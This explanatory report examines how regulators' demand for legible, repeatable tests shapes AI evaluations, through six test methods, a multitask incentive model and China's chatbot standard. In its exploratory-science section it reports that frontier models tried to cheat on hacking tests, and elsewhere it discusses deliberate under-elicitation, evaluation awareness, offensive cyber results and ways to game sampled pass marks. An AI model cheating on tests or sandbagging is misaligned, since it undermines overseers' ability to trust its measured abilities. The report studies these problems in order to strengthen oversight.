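# How regulators' need for clear, repeatable tests affects the design of AI evaluations

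## What does a regulator need from a test, and what other ways are there to examine an AI model?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Companies and academics built most existing evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, concluded that evaluations appeared to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the interests of the public or regulators. Governments have since begun to rely on evaluations in law. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market, to evaluate them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites laws in New York and California that require public reporting of safety evaluations.

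A regulator needs test results that are legible, meaning that an outsider who did not run the test can read the result, check it and act on it. Often the regulator also needs a threshold, a stated score or capability level at which a duty, restriction or classification begins to apply. A threshold that a product must reach to count as compliant is a pass mark. However, much of what researchers know about AI models comes from work with less legible results, such as specialists hunting for failures or long efforts to get a model to perform as well as it can. This raises the question of whether official demand for legible tests pulls money and talent away from that other work, and whether it makes the tests themselves worse by making them easier to game or quicker to go out of date.

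### Why officials prefer results that repeat

Suppose an agency must decide whether a company may sell a model without extra safeguards. It has to treat rival firms alike, so it needs comparable results. Firms plan their launches months ahead, so they need to know the requirements in advance. A firm that is refused may go to court, where a judge with no background in AI will ask how the agency reached its conclusion and whether another laboratory would have reached the same one. Few agencies employ many people who could judge a model themselves. An official who applies a published rule can also answer accusations of favoring a friend or a national champion.

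Firms often want clear rules too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. In the United States, opponents of compulsory evaluation complained to a federal agency about the lack of standards and the cost to small businesses. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites one business group's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for an audit. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), assessors who share no framework start from different threat models (assumptions about who attacks, and how) and score by different rubrics, which makes comparing their findings difficult or meaningless.

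Theodore Porter, a historian of science, traces the taste for numbers to distrust. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers* that people insist on impersonal rules where they do not trust one another's judgment. Members of a close-knit group can rely on tacit skill and reputation, but officials who answer to a large and suspicious public use quantification as a "technology of distance". His plainest example is income tax. If citizens were merely asked to pay a fair share, they would plead hardship. If experts set each person's bill, they might do better than the rules, but bills would vary from place to place and people would soon suspect abuse. So legislators write detailed rules, accountants search them for loopholes, and the authorities write more rules.

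Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 act allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if its benefits exceeded its costs, which set a pass mark of one for the benefit-cost ratio. At first the Corps calculated loosely, watched by congressmen who wanted dams in their districts. Then electric utilities and railroads that stood to lose business sent people to the hearings to question its sampling methods and interest rates. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used different methods to compute the benefits of the same dam and got contradictory answers. With Congress backing the Corps and President Roosevelt backing the Bureau, the fight lasted more than a decade. Disputes like this one led to uniform methods, and both agencies gave up discretion to get them. American accountants had argued in the 1920s and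 1930s that figures mislead without professional interpretation. They largely lost the argument because regulators feared that investors would stop believing the accounts.

This history suggests that a profession ends up with rigid rules when it is too weak to ask for trust and works where large sums and major disputes are involved. AI evaluators fit that description fairly well. The history doesn't settle whether the resulting numbers were good.

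James Scott, a scholar of peasant societies and the state, supplied the word "legibility" and the best-known account of its drawbacks. His essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which draws on his book *Seeing Like a State*, begins with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work well for them, but an ambulance dispatcher needs one standard name, "Route 77". The economist Donald Boudreaux, replying to Scott, stresses that the standard name lets far more people coordinate.

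Two of Scott's cases are relevant to testing. France once taxed houses by counting doors and windows, which was a quick and fairly accurate measure of size. Peasants responded by building with as few openings as they could, which harmed rural health for generations, while the treasury recovered its losses by raising the rate. In 18th-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters measured a forest only by its yield of salable timber, then replanted it with a single species in straight rows so that the real forest matched their tables. Yields held up for nearly a century before exhausted soil, storms and disease reduced them. The peasants adapted to the tax in a way that made its measure less accurate, and the foresters neglected whatever they did not measure. Either problem could arise in AI testing, but only evidence about AI can show whether it does.

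### One question, six methods

An official might ask whether a model would help someone break into a company's network. Researchers have at least six ways to investigate this.

The most legible kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. Many benchmarks are automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, often with the help of another language model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, counts both multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers that a grader marks against a rubric as automated evaluations. Tests of network intrusion usually take the form of "capture the flag", where the model must find a weakness in a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a suite of these challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos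 Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in spring 2026, reports a success rate at each level of difficulty. The rate was 73% on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Building a benchmark usually costs much more than running one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), contributors to a public collection of tests often check their versions on a sample that costs at most $100 to run. Rebuilt tests in that collection are expected to come within 5% of the original result, so a second team that uses the same questions and settings should get nearly the same answer.

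An automated agent task gives the model tools and a goal, then lets it act over many steps while software records how far it gets. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish. Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulation had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks but left open how it would do against good defenses. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, spent under $20 in total on computing for a whole set of hacking challenges, though they expect test networks with active defenders to cost far more to build. A second team with the same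 simulation should get a similar average over ten runs, but one run would give it little information, and a larger budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, would raise the score.

Capability elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, extra computing or further training to find out the most a model can do. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live corporate network with no supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th, while the leader, Claude Mythos, scored 80. The firm then gave Sonnet 5 a harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, and it rivalled the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen sells a defensive product and had an interest in alarming results, but that interest doesn't easily explain so large a jump.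 The original score of 13 is an example of under-elicitation, which is testing that shows less than the model can do, whether by accident or by design.

Eliciting a model's full abilities can make it harder to compare with other models. In one series of tests, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI acknowledges the limit holds the models back. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is would lift the limit, even though keeping it makes for a fairer ranking. Thorough elicitation is also expensive. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) mentions costs of millions of dollars a year. A second team would match the first team's results only if it were as skilled and patient, and a cleverer team might find more.

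In expert red-teaming, specialists search for failures and use each finding to decide what to try next. AISI did something close to this on its own computing environment, with engineers and AI models probing together. The result was an account of a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data through a configuration mistake nobody had noticed. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. Senior engineers' time was the larger expense, because they had to separate the serious reports from the rest. Automated probing and human-led red-teaming both found this flaw, which is mildly reassuring about repeatability, but both were part of the same project. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes red-teaming as dependent on skill and often not rigorous enough, and adds that the worst thing a test uncovers sets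 only a lower limit on the harm a system could do.

A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. For AISI, the research organization RAND recruited 157 people to attempt hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, and gave half of them AI tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found mostly statistically insignificant effects on whether people completed a full attack. On the easiest attack, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The model also refused some requests from half of the participants who had AI.

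Studies of this kind are slow. A comparable trial in biology, with 153 novices over eight weeks, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR counted four frontier models released while it ran. They also tend to be small. Among 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people running them, the median number of participants was 110. A second team using the same model and similar volunteers would probably get broadly similar results, but a team using a newer model might not. In April 2026 Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to an AI agent with only simple instructions, and it solved each in under an hour, including those that nearly every human participant had failed. That retest had no human control group, so it did not strictly measure uplift, but an official who relied on the earlier finding would have been badly out of date within months.

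Researchers also disagree about what an uplift study should deliver. METR observes that messy science is hard to reconcile with policymakers' wish for clean "yes/no" answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that such studies drop formal hypothesis testing and instead describe in detail how people work with the AI. Although an agency making a licensing decision would need a single unambiguous verdict, the paper argues that regulators do not yet need one.

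Exploratory model science studies how and why a model behaves as it does, without a score fixed in advance. On the network question, a researcher might read through records of attacks to see how the model chose its route, or examine the model's internal workings. Sperisen and colleagues happened to notice that one model exploited the progress a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five frontier models it had tested for hacking ability had tried to cheat, over 475 runs for each model, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). A success rate alone would not have shown this. Such work produces an explanation, or a reason to reread earlier scores. Nobody can say in advance what it will cost, because the question changes along the way. A second team could check a finding once it was stated,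 but would probably find something else if it started from nothing.

Benchmarks do well on repeatability in this comparison, but a repeatable test can still lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A model could get the same score on a hacking quiz every time, and a regulator might still learn little about whether it can break into a computer system. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, can inflate the score. A test can also reach saturation, the point at which top models score so high that it no longer tells them apart or rules anything out. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may change the behavior under study. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from more than 100 conference participants, found that AI measurement in general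 falls short on both repeatability and validity.

Still, reproducibility matters to scientists as well as regulators. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) defends it as the standard way for scientists to catch distorted measurements, and argues that the more consequential a safety claim is, the harder it is for outsiders to reproduce the evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of the literature on evaluation practice, lists the tension between standardization and fitness for purpose among the field's unresolved trade-offs.

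### Procedure, question set, threshold

Calls for "standardized tests" conflate three things. A standardized procedure fixes what access testers get, how hard they must try to elicit capabilities, and what they record. A standardized question set fixes the tasks. A numerical threshold fixes the point at which a result has consequences. A written driving test usually has all three. A road test has a procedure and a pass mark but no fixed question set, because the situations a driver faces depend on the traffic.

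Rules on AI can separate them too. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, but does not specify any questions or a pass mark. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which spells out that duty for general-purpose AI, uses "model evaluations" to mean a range of methods. The Act also uses a threshold on its own, presuming systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A regulator can apply that figure without asking the model any questions. A rule could also use a question set on its own, by requiring firms to publish their scores on a named benchmark while letting them choose the prompts, tools and computing budget, and attaching no consequence to the score. The European Commission's research center,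 the JRC, has proposed a combination, in which capability triggers and safety benchmarks would be used together to identify systemic risk.

The usual complaints about standardization apply to different parts of a regulatory system. A developer can train a model on leaked test questions, but gains much less from knowing the test procedure if testers must write new questions each time. The computing threshold has no questions to leak, but it can still become outdated. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said the 10^25 threshold may have suited the handful of models it covered when the Act passed, but doubted that it would remain suitable.

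## Why might rewarding measurable tests draw effort away from other research?

If regulators reward evaluators for clear, repeatable results, evaluators will probably produce more of them. Whether they do less of their other research depends mainly on whether doing more of one kind of work makes the other harder. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an influential economic model of when a fixed wage works better than pay tied to measured results. The aim was to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure part of what they produce. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the exam, and that a flat salary would do less damage.

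### A worked example

Suppose an evaluation team divides its effort between repeatable tests, t1, and open-ended search, t2, which includes expert red-teaming and exploratory study. A regulator can see the test results, so the team earns a reward of w1 for each unit of t1. Each unit of search brings w2, which need not be money. It could be reputation, or the pleasure of finding something new. The team's cost of effort is

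(t1² + t2²)/2 + g·t1·t2

The squared terms mean that each additional unit of work is harder than the last. The number g, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. When g is positive, more work on one task makes additional work on the other harder, and economists call the tasks substitutes. When g is negative, more work on one makes additional work on the other easier, and the tasks are called complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definitions.

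The team adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

w1 = t1 + g·t2

w2 = t2 + g·t1

The first equation gives t1 = w1 − g·t2. Substituting that into the second gives w2 = t2 + g·w1 − g²·t2, and therefore

t2 = (w2 − g·w1)/(1 − g²)

The same steps give t1 = (w1 − g·w2)/(1 − g²). With w2 held at 1, the results are:

| g | Reward for tests (w1) | Effort on tests (t1) | Effort on search (t2) | Search as share of effort |
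|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| −0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.77 | 1.35 | 43% |
| −0.2 | 2 | 2.29 | 1.46 | 39% |

When g is 0.5, raising the reward for tests by half cuts search by half, and doubling it ends search. This happens even though the return on search is unchanged, because spending more effort on tests makes search harder. When g is −0.2, the same increases lead to more search. Total effort rises in both cases, so search may shrink even as the team grows.

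This problem is separate from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it, because the test in the example can stay perfectly accurate even as search stops.

Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper deals with a more extreme case, in which workers care only about their total effort, not how they divide it between tasks. Any reward for the measured task then draws all their effort away from the unmeasured one. They use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and unpleasant. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure, and a contractor trying to earn the bonus would neglect both. Commercial construction contracts do include such bonuses, probably because the work is more standardized and clients can check its quality.

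Field evidence supports the idea that effort shifts toward what is measured. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a review by the economist Ann Bartel, describes a US program that in 2002 began publishing some of the quality measures inspectors recorded at nursing homes. The published measures improved and the unpublished ones got significantly worse, though the researchers lacked the data to say whether residents were worse off overall. This is a fairly close parallel to AI testing because the program acted on whole institutions and relied on publicity. The effect isn't universal. At five Chinese electronics manufacturers, bonuses for output raised both production and the defect rate among workers whose basic pay was a flat hourly wage. Defects did not rise among workers already on piece rates, who may have had little room to speed up.

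### What makes the two kinds of work compete or help each other?

For AI evaluators, g depends largely on what the two kinds of work share. A specialist who can design a sound hacking benchmark can often also find new ways into a network, but can't do both at once. Specialists' time is expensive, as AISI found when it probed its own computing environment. Similarly, if a team has a fixed computing allowance, repeating a benchmark to get a steadier average uses tokens that could have gone to a longer attack on one hard target.

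Time before release may be the tightest constraint. If a developer gives outside testers ten working days with a new model and the required tests take eight, the testers have two days left to explore. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers already scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, which leaves less time for adversarial testing. The pressure it describes comes from commercial competition rather than regulation, but a long list of required tests could add to it.

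Other shared resources make both kinds of work easier. The harness that made Claude Sonnet 5 much better at hacking in Booz Allen's exercise would be as useful to a red team as to a team running a benchmark. Researchers can also use records of scored runs for exploratory study, and AISI needed many runs to learn how often models cheat. A law that requires developers to give testers access to their models could also help, because testers who already have a model can spend another afternoon exploring it with little extra effort.

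Demand for tests may also enlarge the total research budget, and some of the money may reach work that the sponsor never meant to fund. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to target genes in mammalian cells, was very unlikely to work. The NIH funded the grant but urged Capecchi to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it and later shared a Nobel prize for the results. So a grant for safe work can pay for risky work if the sponsor doesn't watch too closely. Capecchi still took a risk, because he expected to lose the funding if the project failed.

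There is a good case that standardized tests help open-ended research. Each failure a red team discovers can become a fixed test, so specialists no longer have to check for it by hand. They can also use odd scores to decide where to look next. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends automation for searching efficiently within a stated threat model, and treats the discovery of new kinds of harm as a separate activity with its own measure of success. If software did most of the routine searching, specialists would have more time for discovery.

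But most of these benefits probably come from the first few standardized tests, because a team needs only one harness and one access agreement, while every additional test takes more expert hours. So g may be negative for a team that runs few standardized tests and positive for one that runs many, and a single constant can't represent both cases. If so, a law that requires a few tests might help open-ended search, while one that requires many would hurt it.

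Holmstrom and Milgrom found that complementarity between two tasks strengthens the case for rewarding the measured one only when doing one makes the other easier for the worker. A score and an expert's report may be worth more to the regulator together than apart, since each covers gaps in the other, but a team paid for scores gains nothing from providing that fuller picture.

### Weaker rewards or separate jobs

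If testing and search compete for effort, a sponsor can pay less for testing, the measured task. In the worked example, each additional unit of testing displaces g units of search. B1 is the public value of one more unit of testing, and B2 is the public value of one more unit of search. The net value of more testing is B1 − g·B2, which is also the best reward to offer if test scores contain no random error. With B1 at 1.5 and B2 at 1, the best reward is 1 when g is 0.5. If testing instead adds to search, with g at −0.2, the best reward is 1.7. Random error in the scores lowers the best reward because it makes the team's income depend on luck.

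A regulator can't justify a heavy reward for scoring well on a benchmark just by showing that the benchmark is repeatable. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward can be zero even for a perfectly reliable measure, if the reward would draw effort away from work that matters enough. A regulator might weaken the reward by publishing a score without attaching a penalty to it.

Two cases in IZA World of Labor's review suggest that weakening the rewards for measured work can shift effort back to other work. An international law firm that had paid its partners only for billable hours cut that commission and added a bonus for other contributions. Partners then spent more time on work such as training junior colleagues, though it's unclear which change mattered because the firm made both at once. In Quebec, doctors who moved from fees for each service to a mix of daily pay and smaller fees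 provided fewer billable services but spent longer on each.

A sponsor could also reward search directly. With g at 0.5, raising w2 by 0.25 for every 0.5 added to w1 would keep search at its original level. Good search is hard to recognize, though. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* suggests measuring how fast testers find kinds of harm that nobody had cataloged. That would give open-ended work its own score, but testers could inflate it by splitting one discovery into several.

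Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the tasks to different people. In their model of two identical workers and many small tasks, one worker should take all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all those that are hard to measure. The employer can then reward measured work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. For AI, one team could run the required tests under contract while another received salaries and a fixed budget, with no target score. *The economics of career concerns, part II*, which models officials who work for their reputations, also favors specialization. It finds that officials have weaker incentives when their agency has several missions, especially if outsiders are unsure what those missions are.

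Even separate teams may draw on the same computing, model access and parent budget. A director who answers to a regulator for test results could shift all three toward the testing team. Separation may also make it harder for red-teamers and benchmark designers to learn from each other, which would be a loss if their work is complementary. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can sort tasks. A factory worker, for instance, can always work faster by taking less care.

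### Do curiosity, reputation and mission protect open-ended work?

The model can also describe researchers who would study AI for its own sake, because it doesn't assume that people work only for money. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without any bonus, and in the worked example curiosity is part of w2. If w2 rises from 1 to 2 with g at 0.5, search starts at 2 instead of 0.67. Raising w1, the reward for tests, from 1 to 1.5 still reduces search by 0.33. Curious researchers do more search to begin with, and it would take a much larger reward for tests to stop them. But each increase in that reward reduces their search by as much as it would for less curious researchers.

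Some evidence suggests that money does not easily change what scientists work on. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that when the NIH offered grants on chosen topics, it took substantial funding to get researchers to change direction even slightly. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), closeness to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the amount offered. Established red-teamers might therefore ignore new funding for benchmarks, but newcomers have less to give up, and an employee whose manager signs a testing contract may have no choice. The difficulty of switching would also make it expensive to bring people back to open-ended work.

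Funding terms can also influence scientists who are motivated by curiosity. Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished NIH grantees. The institute funds people for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Typical NIH grants last about three years and fund projects with defined deliverables. Appointment to the institute raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and output of the most-cited 1% of papers by 96%. Its scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. The institute did not choose its scientists at random, and the prestige and money it offers may explain part of the difference. Still, even these highly accomplished researchers' work appears to have changed with their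 funding.

A surprising discovery can earn a researcher a strong reputation, but colleagues may find a high test score easier to credit. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which applies the multitask model to AI research and peer review, argues that exploratory work is especially vulnerable to neglect because its importance is hard to establish in advance. It cites an experiment in which evaluators, randomly assigned to research proposals, gave lower scores to highly novel ones.

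A shared mission offers more protection against neglecting other research. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* shows that organizations need weaker rewards when their staff believe in the same goals. A safety institute that hired people who cared about finding dangers could rely on them to keep looking. But matching staff to a mission can also make an organization more resistant to innovation, so an institute staffed by believers in one method might be slow to adopt another.

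### How to tell displacement from growth

An increase in standardized testing doesn't show that open-ended work has suffered. New money and new staff could produce the increase without taking anything from existing projects. The two possibilities should leave different traces:

| What to examine | Displacement | Growth alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and money for open-ended work | Fall in absolute terms | Hold steady or rise, even if their share falls |
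| Staff | Specialists move to required tests and nobody replaces them | New recruits run the tests |
| Projects | Teams drop or reject projects because they would yield no score | Existing projects continue beside the new tests |
| Time with a model before release | Required tests use days that testers once spent exploring | Testers get additional days |
| Timing and place | Open-ended work declines after a rule begins, mainly where the rule applies | Open-ended work follows the same trend where no rule applies |

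A falling share is weak evidence of displacement, because the share falls in the worked example even when the tasks help each other. Displacement can also occur while effort on search is rising. Suppose g is 0.5 and public interest in AI safety lifts w2 from 1 to 1.4 while a new rule lifts w1 from 1 to 1.5. Search rises from 0.67 to 0.87, but without the rule it would have reached 1.2. A fall in hours could also have a cause other than displacement, such as better software that lets specialists find the same problems faster.

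Staff can also shift toward tested work without measurable harm. In *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz studied a US law that punished schools whose students failed standardized exams. Pressure from the law led schools to shift time from whole-class teaching to specialist teachers in high-stakes subjects. The effects on students' enjoyment of learning and their achievement in reading, math and science were neutral or positive.

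*High Stakes in Chicago*, by the economist Brian Jacob in Education Next, describes what happened after Chicago tied student promotion and school sanctions to one exam in the late 1990s. Scores on that exam rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other Midwestern cities without such a system. Students improved by 6.8 percentage points on computation questions but only 4.3 on problem-solving, so teachers may have concentrated on the skills that were easiest to teach. Problem-solving did improve, though, and scores on a separate state exam with lower stakes kept rising, so Jacob suggested there may have been no substantial trade-off. However, state exam scores had already been rising before the policy and showed little sign of rising faster afterward. A similar study of AI could compare open-ended work on topics with and without a required test, before and after the requirement began.

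## What happens when a rule sets numerical pass marks, as China's chatbot standard does?

China has the clearest example of a public pass mark for AI. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published TC260-003, a technical document with test methods and target scores for chatbots. It became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the government issued in April 2025 and put into effect that November. More than half of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), consists of instructions for checking whether a company complies. Chatbot makers including Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, as did universities and government bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

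The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended, not compulsory, but it supports a filing system that companies can't easily avoid. Anyone who offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must assess its safety and file it with the authorities. Under Guangzhou's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial internet regulator passes each application to the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Approved services then appear on a public list. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

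### One requirement and several reference figures

The standard's main text sets one pass mark for model outputs, requiring at least 90% of those sampled to be free of the 31 listed risks. Appendix B explains how to test this and adds a separate test of whether the model refuses the right questions. The appendix is labeled "for reference", so most of the figures below come from a suggested method.

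| Part of the test | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of the 31 risks | At least 90% | Requirement |
| Main question bank | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Reference |
| Sample from the main bank | At least 1,000 questions graded by people and at least 1,000 graded by software | Reference |
| Banks of questions to refuse and questions to answer | At least 500 in each, updated monthly | Reference |
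| Sample from each of those banks | At least 300 questions | Reference |
| Refusals among questions to refuse | At least 95% | Reference |
| Refusals among questions to answer | At most 5% | Reference |

The main text requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but it sets no numerical threshold for doing so. Press accounts tend not to separate this requirement from the reference figures. Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance* describes 2,000 questions and a 95% refusal rate as requirements for every model. In the standard, 2,000 is the minimum size of the question bank from which testers draw a sample. Officials may well treat the reference figures as compulsory in practice, since a company that ignored them would have to defend another method.

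Many of the 31 risks are political. The first eight cover content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting the subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Nine more risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern harm to other people, such as defamation or damage to their health. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

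So the test measures both censorship and safety, and adds the two together. Giving an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and encouraging a user to commit suicide could each count as one failure. The list doesn't mention help with hacking or biological weapons, or a model escaping human control, though "endangering national security" might cover some of this.

Chinese chatbots do seem safer in some ways. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that foreign researchers found less violence and pornography in Chinese chatbots' answers than in American ones', and less risk of steering users toward self-harm. It's hard to credit the pass mark with the difference, because Chinese companies also filter their training data and face penalties for illegal content.

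The 90% requirement applies to a model's raw output, before any other software alters it, but users rarely see raw output. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, put 80 sensitive queries to five Chinese chatbot services in March 2025, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese. The services blocked some queries on arrival, blocked others during a web search, and sometimes wrote part or all of an answer before replacing it with an error message. Filters like these may catch some of the failures that a 90% mark permits, but they don't apply when someone downloads a model and runs it privately. According to Woo, much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers did this.

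### What a single percentage hides

With a 90% pass mark, a chatbot can fail 100 times in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, however serious the failures are. Each failure counts equally, whether it is a mildly sexist joke or advice that gets somebody killed.

The composition of the question bank makes this worse. Appendix B calls for at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the "core values" and discrimination groups, and at least 20 on each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. Whoever builds a bank of 2,000 can choose the other 870 freely, and could pick questions that the model handles well. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is one of the risks that need only 20 questions. About 10 of those would appear in a random sample of 1,000, so a model could fail all of them and lose only about one percentage point.

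The refusal test is stricter, allowing only 15 misses in 300 questions. If 20 of the 500 questions in the bank covered one risk, a model that failed completely on that risk would miss about 12. But the bank of questions to refuse need only cover the same 17 risks, which again leave out health. A regulator could fix this by setting a separate pass mark for each risk, or by disqualifying a model for certain failures regardless of its overall score. Either change would make the results harder to summarize in one number.

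### How much depends on luck

Any test that samples questions will sometimes pass a model that should fail. Suppose a model refuses 94% of all the questions it should refuse, one percentage point below the 95% pass mark. In a random sample of 300 such questions, it will miss 18 on average, but it will pass if it misses 15 or fewer. The chance of that is about 28%, by the binomial distribution. If the model takes the test three times with independent samples, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%.

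| True refusal rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least once in three |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 3% | 9% |
| 93% | 10% | 28% |
| 94% | 28% | 63% |
| 95% | 57% | 92% |
| 96% | 85% | Over 99% |

A good model can also fail by chance. One with a true refusal rate of 96% on forbidden questions fails the first test about 15% of the time. If it also refuses 4% of the questions it should answer, it has the same chance of failing the second test, and its chance of passing both on the first attempt is about 72%.

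These figures assume a very large pool of questions. A company with the minimum bank of 500 would use more than half of it in a single sample, which leaves less room for chance. Even so, a model that misses 30 of the 500, and so falls below the mark, would pass about 17% of the time if it always responds to each question in the same way. Its chance of passing at least once in three tries would be about 42%, and the standard sets no limit on attempts.

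With a larger sample of about 1,600 questions, the 94% model would pass only about 5% of the time. Alternatively, the regulator could keep 300 questions and require at least 292 refusals, a score of 97.3%. Any model with a true rate of 95% or less would then pass less than 5% of the time, but an adequate model with a true rate of 96% would fail about 85% of the time. Luck affects the 90% test less because its sample is larger. A model with a true rate of 89% reaches the mark on a sample of 1,000 about 17% of the time, and it has to do so under both human and automated grading.

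Asking more questions can't correct a mistake that the grader makes consistently. The standard lets software grade outputs using keywords and classification models. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that tests automated graders along with chatbots, gives an example of a grader misjudging the response to a trick query built around translation. If graders tend to overlook a certain kind of harmful answer, the results will make the model look safer than it is.

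### Preparing for the exam

A company that does its own assessment writes the questions and decides what counts as a wrong answer. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), reported that the CAC required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check for safe answers. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Both figures are at least ten times the minimums the national standard later set. Under Appendix B, whoever prepares the assessment also sets the criteria for recognizing each risk.

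Section 5.1 of the standard goes further. Its optional measures for making a model safer include building a bank of questions that cause risky outputs, using the bank to optimize the model, and then testing the model again. This is sensible advice, since engineers improve most products by finding faults, fixing them and checking the fixes. But the standard doesn't require the second test to use questions the model has never seen. A model could learn to handle the bank without becoming any safer on other questions, which is one of several ways to game a known test.

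The standard includes some safeguards. Companies must update the question bank every month, which makes memorizing old questions less useful, though changing a handful each month would satisfy the wording. People grade one sample and software grades another. Providers also need a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after any important update to the model.

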